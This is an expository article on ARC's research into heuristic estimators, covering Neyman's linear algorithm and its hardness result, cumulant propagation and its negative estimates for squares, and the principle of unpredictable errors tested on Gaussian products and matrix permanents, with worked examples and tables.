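1. Collect every linear inequality that the arguments prove, and ignore any argument that is not a valid proof of one.
2. Add the equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different bits fixed.
3. Find any set of estimates that satisfies all of these constraints.
4. Give a score to each combination of fixed bits that appears in the constraints, so that the scores reproduce the estimates from step 3. The estimate for a single input is the sum of the scores of all the combinations it matches.

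For example, the circuit x₁ AND x₂ outputs 1 only when both bits are 1. Suppose the arguments prove that the circuit outputs 1 on a quarter of all inputs, on half of the inputs with x₁ = 1, and on half of the inputs with x₂ = 1. The algorithm starts every input's score at −1/4, then adds 1/2 if x₁ = 1 and another 1/2 if x₂ = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Actual output | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
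| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The four estimates average 1/4, and the two with x₁ = 1 average 1/2, as the proofs require. But the estimate for the input (0, 0) is negative, although the output can only be 0 or 1. A proof that this output is not negative would correct the estimate. With n input bits, however, correcting every estimate could take up to 2ⁿ such proofs.

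Neyman shows that this problem is unavoidable if the estimator has to be efficient. His proof uses formulas with k clauses. Each clause names three variables and a required value for each, and holds if at least one variable has its required value. The formula outputs 1 if every clause holds. For any setting of the variables, a clause with randomly chosen required values fails with probability 1/8, so the share of inputs on which the formula outputs 1, averaged over all choices of required values, is (7/8)ᵏ. Counting the inputs that satisfy one particular formula is much harder.

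Neyman combines all these formulas into one large circuit, whose inputs are both the variables and the required values. He gives the estimator a proof that the overall share is (7/8)ᵏ. For each clause, he adds eight short proofs, one for each way of choosing its required values, that the output is 0 whenever all three variables have the wrong value. With ten clauses, this makes 81 proofs. If every estimate must lie between 0 and 1, the rest follows:

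- The estimates for the inputs that violate a given clause in a given way average 0. None of them can be negative, so all of them are 0.
- On every other input the circuit outputs 1, and the estimate can be at most 1.
- The average over all inputs has to equal the true share, (7/8)ᵏ. This is only possible if each of these other estimates is exactly 1.

The estimator would therefore be right about every input. By linearity, it would also return the exact share for any formula, and so count the formula's solutions. If it ran in polynomial time (no faster growth than some fixed power of the input length), then the classes of computational problems P and PP would be equal, though computer scientists generally believe they are different. Unless they are equal, an efficient estimator must violate linearity or respect for proofs, or return impossible probabilities for some circuits.

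An estimator with this flaw can still be informative. For each variable in a formula, Neyman calculates the average share over all formulas that require the same values of that variable. Given proofs of these averages, his algorithm produces the same estimate as a linear regression. This estimate explained 78% of the variance in the true shares across 10,000 random formulas with ten variables and five clauses.

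Neyman is less satisfied with step 3, which accepts any estimates that fit the constraints. A less arbitrary choice would be the centre of the region of possible values, much like the midpoint estimator but for many quantities at once. If all we know about three circuits is that their shares lie between 0 and 1, the centre gives 1/2 for each. Suppose someone then mentions a fourth circuit, which outputs 1 when all three of the others do, and lists the inequalities that its share must satisfy. These hold for any three circuits, so they add no information about the original three. Yet the estimate for each of the three rises to 14/25, because the fourth share has more room to vary when the others are larger. If the other three are all 0.1, it can be anything from 0 to 0.1, but if they are all 0.5, it can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The region therefore contains more possibilities with larger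 shares, and its centre moves up. The condition on irrelevant arguments should prevent this kind of change, but Neyman finds it difficult to define irrelevance formally.

He is not convinced he has found the right set of conditions. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops another condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Neyman's algorithm also doesn't use the presumption of independence. Given no arguments, it returns 0 for every circuit, and because it uses only proofs, it could not take into account the argument that SHA-256 produces unbiased bits.

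## Cumulant propagation, a candidate that fails

Two years before Neyman's algorithm, Christiano and colleagues tried cumulant propagation, a method with the opposite strengths. It starts by treating all quantities as independent, then corrects for the correlations listed in its arguments. It gets many averages right that the independence assumption alone gets wrong. But it can also return a negative average for a square, and they knew of no efficient way to fix this in general.

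### A circuit with a shared gate

Christiano and colleagues propose boolean circuits as a test domain because estimating how often an expression is true for random inputs extends a familiar task in logic, which is deciding whether it is true for every input. They think an estimator that can't give coherent probabilities for circuits is unlikely to do so for the statements in a complex argument.

The simplest method treats the two inputs of every gate as independent. Each input bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If a gate's inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q, its output is 1 with probability

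- pq for AND
- 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for OR
- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

They apply this to a circuit with three input bits:

a = XOR(z₁, z₃) AND OR(z₁, z₂)

b = XOR(z₁, z₃) AND OR(z₂, z₃)

C = XOR(a, b)

The gate XOR(z₁, z₃) gets a probability of 1/2 and each OR gate gets 3/4, so a and b get 3/8 each. The estimate for C is then 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. With only eight possible inputs, we can check them all.

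| z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | a | b | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true probability is 2/8, or 25%. The estimates for a and b are correct, since each is 1 on three of the eight inputs. The error comes from the last step, which assumes that a and b are independent. Both are 1 on a quarter of the inputs, whereas independence would give about 14%.

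Most of this correlation comes from the gate that a and b share. Whenever XOR(z₁, z₃) outputs 0, a and b are both 0, and so is C. If we account for this and treat the two OR gates as independent in the other half of cases, they differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. The estimate for C becomes 1/2 × 3/8 = 12/64, which is much closer to the true 16/64. The remaining error arises because both OR gates depend on z₂, and because z₁ and z₃ always differ when the shared gate outputs 1.

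An argument could also correct the estimate by including one more number, the probability that a and b are both 1, which is 1/4. The estimate for C is then 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is exact. In a larger circuit, someone has to choose which of the many possible correlations to track.

### Propagating means and covariances

Christiano and colleagues develop their method on arithmetic circuits, where each gate adds or multiplies two real numbers. The inputs are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1), and they want to estimate the circuit's average output.

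Mean propagation is the counterpart of the simple rule for boolean circuits. It goes through the circuit in order and estimates the mean of each node. An input has mean 0, and a constant has its own value as its mean. For a sum, the method adds the two means, which is always correct if those means are correct. For a product, it multiplies them, which is correct only if the two factors are uncorrelated. For example, it estimates the mean of z₁² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean is 1.

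Covariance propagation also estimates the variance of each node and its covariance with every earlier node. Inputs have variance 1, constants have variance 0, and both have covariance 0 with earlier nodes. The table gives the rules for a new node that adds or multiplies X and Y, where W is any other earlier node.

| New node | Mean | Covariance with W | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y | E[X] + E[Y] | Cov(X, W) + Cov(Y, W) | Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2Cov(X, Y) |
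| XY | E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) | E[Y]Cov(X, W) + E[X]Cov(Y, W) | Var(X)Var(Y) + Cov(X, Y)² + E[Y]²Var(X) + E[X]²Var(Y) + 2E[X]E[Y]Cov(X, Y) |

For example, in the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so mean propagation gives 0 × 1 = 0. But z₂ appears in both factors and has variance 1, so the factors have covariance 1, and covariance propagation gives 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, since the result is z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂², where the first three terms average 0 and the last averages 1.

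The rules for sums and for the mean of a product are exact, but the other two rules for products rely on a guess. For example, the covariance of XY with W depends on how all three variables interact, which their pairwise covariances don't determine. The method assumes that the variables are jointly Gaussian, because the Gaussian is the maximum entropy distribution for given means and covariances.

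Christiano and colleagues found that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, but they give no figures. They also found it hard to state formally how it is better, because it is easy to construct circuits where its estimate is worse than guessing 0.

### Interactions among three or more variables

Cumulants extend covariance to larger groups of variables. The joint cumulant κ(X₁, …, Xₙ) is the part of the average of X₁X₂…Xₙ that smaller groups of the variables don't account for. For a single variable it is the mean, and for two it is the covariance. For three variables, the definition is

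E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + E[X]E[Y]E[Z].

The average of any product of variables equals a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups. Each term is the product of the groups' cumulants.

Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips that take the value +1 or −1, and Z = XY. All three variables have mean 0, and any two of them are independent, so their covariances are also 0. But XYZ is always 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1, which reflects a dependence among the three variables that doesn't appear in any pair.

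If two variables are independent, every cumulant involving both of them and no others is 0, including those that repeat a variable, such as κ(X, X, Y). For bounded variables the reverse is also true. Christiano and colleagues generalise this by saying that n variables have no n-way interaction if every cumulant involving all of them and no others is 0. They propose assuming by default that there is no interaction until somebody points one out. Jointly Gaussian variables have no interactions among three or more, so covariance propagation already makes this assumption for three variables.

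In cumulant propagation, an argument is a list of groups of nodes whose cumulants the algorithm should track. A group may contain the same node more than once. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the list so that groups involving only early nodes come before groups involving later ones.
2. In each group, replace the latest node by its definition. An input has κ(z, z) = 1, and all its other cumulants are 0. A constant has only a mean.
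3. If the latest node is a sum X + Y, add the cumulant with X in its place to the cumulant with Y in its place.
4. If it is a product XY, take the cumulant with X and Y as separate members. Then divide the other members of the group between X and Y in every possible way, multiply the two resulting cumulants each time, and add these products.
5. Whenever one of these calculations needs a cumulant that is not on the list, use 0.
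6. Return the mean of the final node.

For a group with one other member, W, the product rule gives κ(X, Y, W) + E[Y]Cov(X, W) + E[X]Cov(Y, W). This is the covariance rule in the table above plus a three-way term.

To see how the choice of advice affects the estimate, take a circuit with one input z and three product gates:

x = z × z

y = x × x

w = x × y

The output w is z⁶, and its true average is 15. The estimate improves as the argument lists more cumulants.

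| Cumulants on the list | Estimate of E[z⁶] |
|---|---|
| The means of x, y and w | 0 |
| Also κ(z, z) | 1 |
| Also κ(x, z, z), κ(x, x) and κ(x, y) | 7 |
| Also κ(x, x, z, z) and κ(x, x, x) | 15 |

In the third row, the mean of x is 1 and its variance is 2, so the mean of y is 1 × 1 + 2 = 3. Without κ(x, x, x), the algorithm calculates the covariance of x and y as 4 and estimates 1 × 3 + 4 = 7. κ(x, x, x) is 8, because z² is never negative but is occasionally very large. Including it raises the covariance to 12 and the estimate to 15. The algorithm also needs κ(x, x, z, z) to calculate κ(x, x, x), so someone has to know to list both.

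Listing every cumulant soon becomes impractical. A circuit with 1,000 nodes has about 500,000 variances and covariances, 167 million three-way cumulants and 42 billion four-way cumulants. A well-chosen argument lists only the important ones, and the running time then grows with roughly the square of the list's length. The algorithm combines arguments by merging their lists, so repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference, as the conditions for an estimator require.

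### Negative averages for squares

The trouble starts when an argument lists some covariances but leaves out others that they constrain. In the earlier example, X, Y and Z have variances of 1 and the two listed covariances are 0.9. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z), and cumulant propagation returns −1.2 because it sets the unlisted covariance to 0. The maximum entropy repair, which raised the estimate to 0.42, uses the formula

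Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y)Cov(Y, Z)/Var(Y).

The error grows with the number of variables. Christiano and colleagues consider a chain of variables, each with a variance of 1. Neighbouring variables have a covariance of 0.9, and the argument lists no other covariances. They add up the variables with alternating signs and estimate the variance of the total. The estimate is 5 − 1.8 × 4 = −2.2 for five variables and 100 − 1.8 × 99, or about −78, for 100. The maximum entropy repair sets the covariance of variables k places apart to 0.9ᵏ, which gives estimates of about 1.1 for five variables and 5.8 for 100.

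This repair takes time proportional to the length of the chain. It is also fast when the listed covariances form a tree, which branches but has no loops. For other patterns, we can avoid the problem by tracking every covariance, but then we lose the speed that the list was meant to provide.

The amount of computation matters even for a neural network with two layers and no non-linear function. If each layer has m nodes, the variance of one output is a sum of m³ terms, or a billion terms for m = 1,000. An argument that lists about m covariances covers around a million of these terms. If they add up to a negative number, the rest must outweigh them because a variance can't be negative, but we don't know by how much. Christiano and colleagues did not know a good general estimate for the rest that is significantly faster than calculating all the variances exactly.

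For higher cumulants, even maximum entropy can fail. They give an example with a single variable X, which has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100. Its third and fifth cumulants are 0, and the argument doesn't list the sixth. Setting the sixth cumulant to 0 makes the average of X⁶ equal to 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515. They then estimate the average of another square:

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000E[X²] − 200E[X⁴] + E[X⁶].

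They calculate 10,000 − 20,000 + 1,515 = −8,485, using 100 as the average of X⁴. But 100 is the fourth cumulant, and the average of X⁴ is 100 + 3 = 103. The corrected result, 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085, is still negative, so the conclusion is the same. For the averages of all such squares to be non-negative, the average of X⁶ must be at least 103² = 10,609, about seven times the estimate of 1,515.

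Maximum entropy can't supply a better value here because no maximum entropy distribution exists. For a variance of 1, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, but its fourth cumulant is 0. A distribution that is almost always Gaussian but very rarely takes a huge value can come close to that entropy. If X is +100 or −100 once in a million draws, these draws add only 0.01 to the variance, but they add 100 to the average of X⁴ and a million to the average of X⁶. If X is instead +1,000 or −1,000 once in ten billion draws, the distribution is even closer to a Gaussian, but the average of X⁶ rises to about 100 million. As the huge values become larger and rarer, the entropy approaches the Gaussian's without reaching it, and the average of X⁶ grows without limit.

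A related problem involves the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and each column. If the table lists the covariances of some variables, its permanent can't be negative, because it equals a sum of squares. Take three variables with variances of 1 and covariances of −0.5. One of the six products is 1, three are 0.25 and two are −0.125, so the permanent is 1.5. If an argument includes only the two negative products, the estimate of the permanent is −0.25.

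A table with 20 rows has more than two billion billion products, too many to check individually. Christiano and colleagues know a better estimate for some special selections of products, but not in general. They treat the problem as a useful test because a weighted version of the same sum gives the average of (X₁X₂…Xₙ)² for Gaussian variables.

### Why not replace negative estimates with zero?

One possible fix is to return 0 whenever the estimate is negative and an argument proves that the quantity is a square or a sum of squares. For the three variables, this replaces −1.2 with 0, which is closer to the truth. But the true value can be 0 only if X − 2Y + Z is always 0, which the known covariances rule out. Returning 0 also assumes that the terms we haven't calculated exactly cancel the ones we have. Christiano and colleagues object that this throws away all the information in the original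 estimate.

The simple version of the fix also breaks linearity. The estimates for X², 4Y², Z², −4XY, −4YZ and 2XZ still add up to −1.2, although the estimate for their sum is now 0. We could restore linearity by changing the estimate of Cov(X, Z) to 0.6, since −1.2 + 2 × 0.6 = 0. But then the estimated average of (X − 1.8Y + Z)² is negative, at −0.04, so a proper repair has to make the estimates for all squares consistent at once.

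Another option is to ignore the listed correlations when they cause trouble. Suppose A, B, C and D all have mean 0, A and B have a covariance of 1, and so do C and D. If we ignore these covariances, we estimate the average of ABCD as 0, while cumulant propagation gives 1 × 1 = 1. The covariances seem like a good reason to expect a positive average, and Christiano and colleagues worry that an estimator that ignores them might have to ignore essentially all information.

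Neyman later showed that efficient estimators must sometimes return impossible probabilities. That result doesn't excuse these failures, because it allows an estimator to be wrong about outputs for which it has no proof, and here the proof takes one line. Christiano and colleagues' priority for formalising the presumption of independence was to find an algorithm without this defect. They thought that estimates above 1 or below 0 for boolean circuits were closely connected to the same problem. They said that if no estimate better than 0 were possible for the two-layer example, that would cast doubt on some of their intuitions about why estimates from partial information should be feasible.

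### Whether statistics and logic belong together

Cumulant propagation uses correlations well but cannot incorporate a one-line proof about a square. This could be a technical defect, or a sign that statistical estimation and logical deduction don't belong in one formalism. A researcher who spent about three months on a work trial at ARC came away with the second, more pessimistic view. The same researcher withdraws that objection in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* but keeps several narrower ones.

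The original objection was that ARC had joined two unrelated things. A random whole number is divisible by 4 with probability 1/4 and by 6 with probability 1/6, but by both with probability 1/12 rather than 1/24, because all multiples of 4 and 6 are even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4, a third by 6, and a sixth by both, as independence predicts. But to prove this independence, we have to show that the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are exactly the multiples of 12. That proof is ordinary arithmetic, and the statistical language adds nothing to it. Simple independence assumptions also work well in statistical models of the world, but the critic saw no reason to infer a common theory from this.

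ARC's best answer is that logic and statistics play different roles in the same argument. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a boolean circuit. Suppose someone proves that the circuit outputs 1 exactly when ten intermediate bits are all 1, and that each of these bits is 1 half the time. If the bits seem unrelated, the estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should be 1/1,024. If someone then proves that two of the bits are almost always equal, the estimate should rise to about 1/512. The proofs alone don't determine the probability, but they establish the facts that the presumption of independence needs to produce an estimate.

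The critic changed position after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and further thought about the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that a sufficiently striking regularity in a formal system always has an explanation. For example, a circuit with 20 input bits and five output bits might never output 00000. A random function of that size has about a million possible inputs, so the chance that it never outputs 00000 is less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. But if the circuit's last output bit depends on only three input bits, it has only eight input settings to cover. A random rule then makes that bit always 1 with probability 1/256, which rules out 00000.

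This explanation combines a statistical estimate with a logical step. Other explanations need much more logic. If a circuit always outputs 0 because part of it checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, we have to know whether the hypothesis is true to explain the output fully. A complete list of the reasons why circuits have surprising properties therefore requires both statistical and logical reasoning. This seems a good reason to look for a formalism that covers both, but it depends on a conjecture and doesn't show that such a formalism exists.

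The critic still thinks the most ambitious versions of the programme will fail. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography makes it possible to hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without a secret key. No single presumption of independence is correct either, since whether two sets of bits in a particular circuit are independent is itself a mathematical question. The critic once sketched an argument that, under some assumptions, logic with heuristic arguments is ordinary logic with extra axioms. Heuristic arguments could still be useful in that case, just as mathematicians have special methods for solving equations in whole numbers even though such equations can encode any logical statement.

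*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* recommends less work on universal questions of logic and cryptography and more on specific systems with stated assumptions. Wu and colleagues have since applied the cumulant method to one such system, wide neural networks with random weights.

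## Why an estimator should not predict its own errors

Neyman's algorithm satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but an argument that adds no information can still change its estimates. These two conditions are therefore too weak to single out a good estimator. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Neyman and three co-authors study a further condition, the principle of unpredictable errors, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that the next argument would probably raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already.

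### Two laws from probability theory

The principle comes from a fact about ordinary averages. Toss two fair coins and let Y be the number of heads. Before seeing either coin, we expect Y to be 1. After seeing the first coin, we expect 1.5 if it shows heads and 0.5 if it shows tails. These two values average 1, so nobody can tell in advance which way the estimate will move. This is an example of the law of iterated expectations:

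E[E[Y | more information] | less information] = E[Y | less information].

A stronger law also rules out overreaction. Suppose someone guesses 2 heads after the first coin lands heads and 0 after it lands tails. These guesses still average 1. After heads, the true number is 2 or 1, so the guess is 0.5 too high on average, and after tails it is 0.5 too low. Anyone who has seen the first coin can therefore predict the direction of the error. The correct estimates, 1.5 and 0.5, are too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the first coin shows. In general, the error in a conditional expectation is uncorrelated with any quantity that depends only on the information already used. The five researchers call this the projection law.

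### The same laws for arguments

A heuristic estimator updates its estimates on arguments instead of information. In the researchers' main example, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. The digits are not random, but without calculating any roots, a reasonable guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. Given proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

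The counterpart of the law of iterated expectations is a property called iterated estimation. For every expression Y, every list of arguments Π and every list Π′ that contains only arguments from Π,

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

The inner estimate uses all of Π, and the outer estimate is a guess at the inner one from Π′ alone. If Π contains the proofs for √101 and √102 and Π′ contains only the first, the inner estimate is 90, but the outer estimate should be 90.5. This is because the outer estimator may not use the proof for √102, even though that proof appears in the expression it is estimating.

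The counterpart of the projection law is error orthogonality. For all expressions X and Y, and all lists Π₁ and Π₂ that contain only arguments from Π,

Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of another quantity that uses the same arguments or a subset of them. The formula means that, as far as the outer estimator can tell, the second factor gives no information about the first.

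The restriction on Π₂ is necessary because someone with an extra argument can often predict an error. Let X be the digit for √101, let Π and Π₁ be empty, and let Π₂ contain the proof that this digit is 5. The outer estimator then estimates the error as 90.5 − 90 = 0.5 and multiplies it by the default estimate of 4.5 for X, which gives 2.25 instead of 0.

Both properties are hard to use in a search for a good estimator. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognises expressions of the form Ẽ(Y, Π) and returns Ẽ(Y, Π′), but an estimator with this rule could still reason badly elsewhere. The researchers don't know whether the rule would still work for an estimator that also satisfied linearity and respect for proofs. Even the simplest equation that follows from either property contains the estimator's own code, so a designer can't use it to work out what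 the estimator should return for any simple quantity.

### Accuracy over a distribution of problems

The researchers tried to avoid both difficulties by replacing the outer estimator with an ordinary average. Let D be a probability distribution over estimation problems, Y the true value of a problem drawn from D, and f(Y) an estimate of it. Let X be a predictor, meaning some other number calculated from the problem. The estimator f is X-accurate over D if

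E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0,

where the average is over D. If X is always 1, this means that the errors average 0, and f is 1-accurate. If X is f(Y) itself, f is self-accurate. An estimator that is X-accurate for every X in some set is multiaccurate for that set, a term from research on algorithmic fairness. Iterated estimation corresponds to 1-accuracy, and error orthogonality to self-accuracy.

For example, suppose each problem is to find Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows four possible estimators.

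| Estimator f | Average error | Average of error × c₁ | Average of error × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3c₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4c₁ | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| 2c₁ + 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Only 2c₁ has all three properties. It is not a perfect estimator, since it ignores c₂, but it makes the best use of c₁.

This is the link to linear regression. If we add a multiple of X to f, the multiple that most reduces the average squared error is

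E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] / E[X²],

which is 0 exactly when f is X-accurate. For the estimator 3c₂ and the predictor c₁ it is 2, and adding 2c₁ gives the exact answer. Linear regression chooses the weighted sum of several predictors with the smallest average squared error. No multiple of any predictor can improve that sum, so its errors are uncorrelated with all of them, in the sense that each product averages 0. It is the only weighted sum of the predictors with this property, and it is also self-accurate.

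An estimator could therefore merge heuristic arguments by regression. Each argument becomes a short program that produces an estimate for any problem in D, and the estimator takes a weighted combination of these estimates. Finding the weights, however, requires the correlation between each pair of estimates over D.

### Products of normal variables

The researchers tested this idea on the average of a product Z₁Z₂…Zₙ, where the variables are jointly normal (that is, jointly Gaussian) with mean 0. They chose it because it is one of the simplest quantities that nobody can compute efficiently, and because it captures the difficulty that multiplication causes in an arithmetic circuit. By a theorem that Isserlis published in 1918, the average is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. For four variables there are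 three terms:

- A = Cov(Z₁, Z₂) × Cov(Z₃, Z₄)
- B = Cov(Z₁, Z₃) × Cov(Z₂, Z₄)
- C = Cov(Z₁, Z₄) × Cov(Z₂, Z₃)

For 20 variables there are about 655 million.

An argument in this test adds up some of the terms and ignores the rest. It may select terms only by combining selections that don't overlap or by multiplying selections for separate groups of variables. For example, it can divide 40 variables into ten groups of four, add up three terms for each group, and multiply the ten sums. This covers 3¹⁰ = 59,049 terms with very little work. In the distribution D, the covariances between different variables are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

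Each argument is 1-accurate and self-accurate by itself. Suppose that with four variables one argument gives A + B and another gives B + C. If A = 2, B = 1 and C = 1, these estimates are 3 and 2, while the true value is 4. Adding them counts B twice and gives 5. Regression multiplies each estimate by 2/3 before adding them, which gives 3.33. The regression estimate has an average squared error of 1/3 over D, compared with 1 for either argument alone or the plain sum. If two arguments each cover s terms and share t of them, regression multiplies each estimate by s/(s + t).

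The obstacle is finding t. Two short arguments can each cover an enormous number of terms, and the researchers proved that counting the terms they share is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof converts any formula with three variables in each clause into two arguments. Each term in the first corresponds to a setting of all the variables. Each term in the second satisfies every clause but may give the same variable different values in different clauses. The two arguments share exactly the terms that correspond to the formula's solutions.

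This result covers only weighted sums of the two estimates. With four variables, an estimator could list A, B and C and add each once. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that no efficient method can merge all such arguments accurately.

They also tried to merge arguments approximately. Their algorithm picks random terms from one argument, finds what share of them also belong to the other, and uses this to estimate the regression weights. They proved that it runs in polynomial time unless some of the arguments are nearly redundant. It can take exponential time if two arguments cover exponentially many terms and differ in only one. They believe that a modified form of regression would remove this problem, but that its result might no longer be self-accurate. Self-accuracy matters because an extremely noisy estimate can pass the approximate test for every other predictor.

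### Permanents

The other test was the permanent of an n × n table, whose products each take one number from every row and column. Here the regression weights are easy to find, and the trouble comes from the estimates themselves. The researchers allowed three arguments, each based on a presumption of independence:

- The row estimate is n!/nⁿ times the product of the row totals. It ignores the rule that the chosen numbers must come from different columns.
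- The column estimate does the same with column totals and ignores the rule about rows.
- The matrix estimate is n!/n²ⁿ times the nth power of the total of all entries. It ignores both rules.

In D, every entry is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. For a 2 × 2 table, regression on the three estimates and a constant then gives

row estimate + column estimate − matrix estimate + 1/2.

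This merge is accurate for all three arguments, but it can return a negative permanent for a matrix with no negative entries. The table below compares it with another merge, which multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides the result by the matrix estimate.

| Rows of the table | True permanent | Row | Column | Matrix | Regression | Row × column / matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
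| (4, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.375 | 0.89 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

A bad first estimate would be acceptable if someone could correct it by pointing out that the entries are not negative, but the researchers know of no natural correction that keeps the merge accurate. An estimator could return a fixed number for every table without negative entries and use regression for the rest. With suitably chosen numbers, this might satisfy the accuracy conditions, but it would ignore all three arguments whenever the correction applies.

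The merge in the last column has a better justification. Like the twin prime estimate, it starts with a crude guess and multiplies it by a correction for each fact the guess leaves out. The correction for choosing from different rows is the row estimate divided by the matrix estimate, and the correction for columns is the column estimate divided by the matrix estimate. The result is never negative for these tables, but it is too low on average. Over all 16 possible 2 × 2 tables of zeros and ones, it averages about 0.41 (counting 0/0 as 0), while the true permanent averages 0.5.

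### Rejecting accuracy but keeping the principle

The researchers concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. Neither test is decisive alone, because the hardness proof leaves room for cleverer merges and the case against regression on permanents depends partly on a judgement about which corrections are natural. But the permanents show that accuracy can favour a merge with absurd results over one that follows from the presumption of independence. Accuracy concerns what we can gain by adding a multiple of a predictor, so it doesn't fit estimates that multiply corrections together.

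*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* names the choice of D as perhaps the greatest limitation. In the permanent example, a 2 × 2 table drawn from D has all positive entries with probability 1/16, and a 10 × 10 table with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Regression therefore gives almost no weight to all-positive tables, even if they are the only ones we care about. A different D would produce different weights, and the original question does not determine which D to use. An estimator is supposed to give a best guess from its arguments, without an arbitrary background distribution.

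The researchers still believe that a good estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they had not found one they were happy with. They proposed looking for models of a network's activations instead. The simplest would fit a Gaussian distribution to each layer in turn, but they expected to need much richer models to explain arbitrary behaviours.

ARC has since adopted a different kind of standard instead of repairing its definition of accuracy. ARC says that before 2025 it had no particular benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. Under its matching sampling principle, the average squared error must now be small compared with sampling, but errors no longer have to be uncorrelated with a list of predictors. ARC reports meeting this standard for one version of the permanent problem, in which each entry is +1 or −1 with equal chance. *Mechanistic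 estimation for expectations of random products* applies a more general method to both random permanents and random logical formulas. These results still depend on a distribution of problems, and they don't provide a rule for merging whatever arguments someone supplies.

This work still uses the idea of unpredictable errors informally. A researcher at ARC says that many of its current algorithms combine terms that are "subjectively uncorrelated", meaning that a smart reasoner with limited computing power would see no correlation between them. Calculating one term therefore gives no reason to revise the guesses for the others, just as calculating the digit for √101 gives no reason to revise the guess for √102.

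## Explaining a fact versus gathering evidence for it

Someone estimating the sum of the twenty digits by sampling might calculate only the digit for √101, which is 5, take it as typical, and estimate the total as 20 × 5 = 100. The digit for √101 would then change their guess for √102 as well. An estimator that treats the digits as unrelated changes only the guess for √101 and returns 90.5. Christiano and colleagues call reasoning "inductive" if it infers unseen values from observed ones, and "deductive" if it works out what follows from a definition. They think a deductive estimate can help explain why a quantity has its value, while an inductive one is only evidence of that value.

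### From proofs to heuristic arguments

Their argument starts with mathematical proof and has three premises:

1. A short proof often shows why something is true.
2. It does so because of the structure it reveals, not because it is certain.
3. A heuristic argument can reveal the same structure without being certain.

If all three hold, a heuristic argument can also be an explanation.

To illustrate the first premise, suppose we run a boolean circuit C on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time. If C output 1 on only 99% of all inputs, we would get this result about four times in 100,000, so the true share is almost certainly higher. Christiano and colleagues find such a test more convincing than a heuristic estimate close to 1, because the estimate might leave out an important connection. But we learn from the test only that something about C makes it output 1, but not what it is.

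Suppose someone examines the gates and finds that C calculates a complicated bit a and then outputs a OR NOT a. This gives a one-line proof that C always outputs 1, because either a or NOT a must be 1. The proof also shows that the output would still be 1 if we replaced the calculation of a with any other, but might not be if we replaced only one of the two copies of a.

The proof is also certain, unlike the test, but greater certainty doesn't make something a better explanation. Testing C on a million samples instead of a thousand would leave less doubt, but we would learn nothing more about how C works. A proof that checks every input separately is completely certain but is still a poor explanation.

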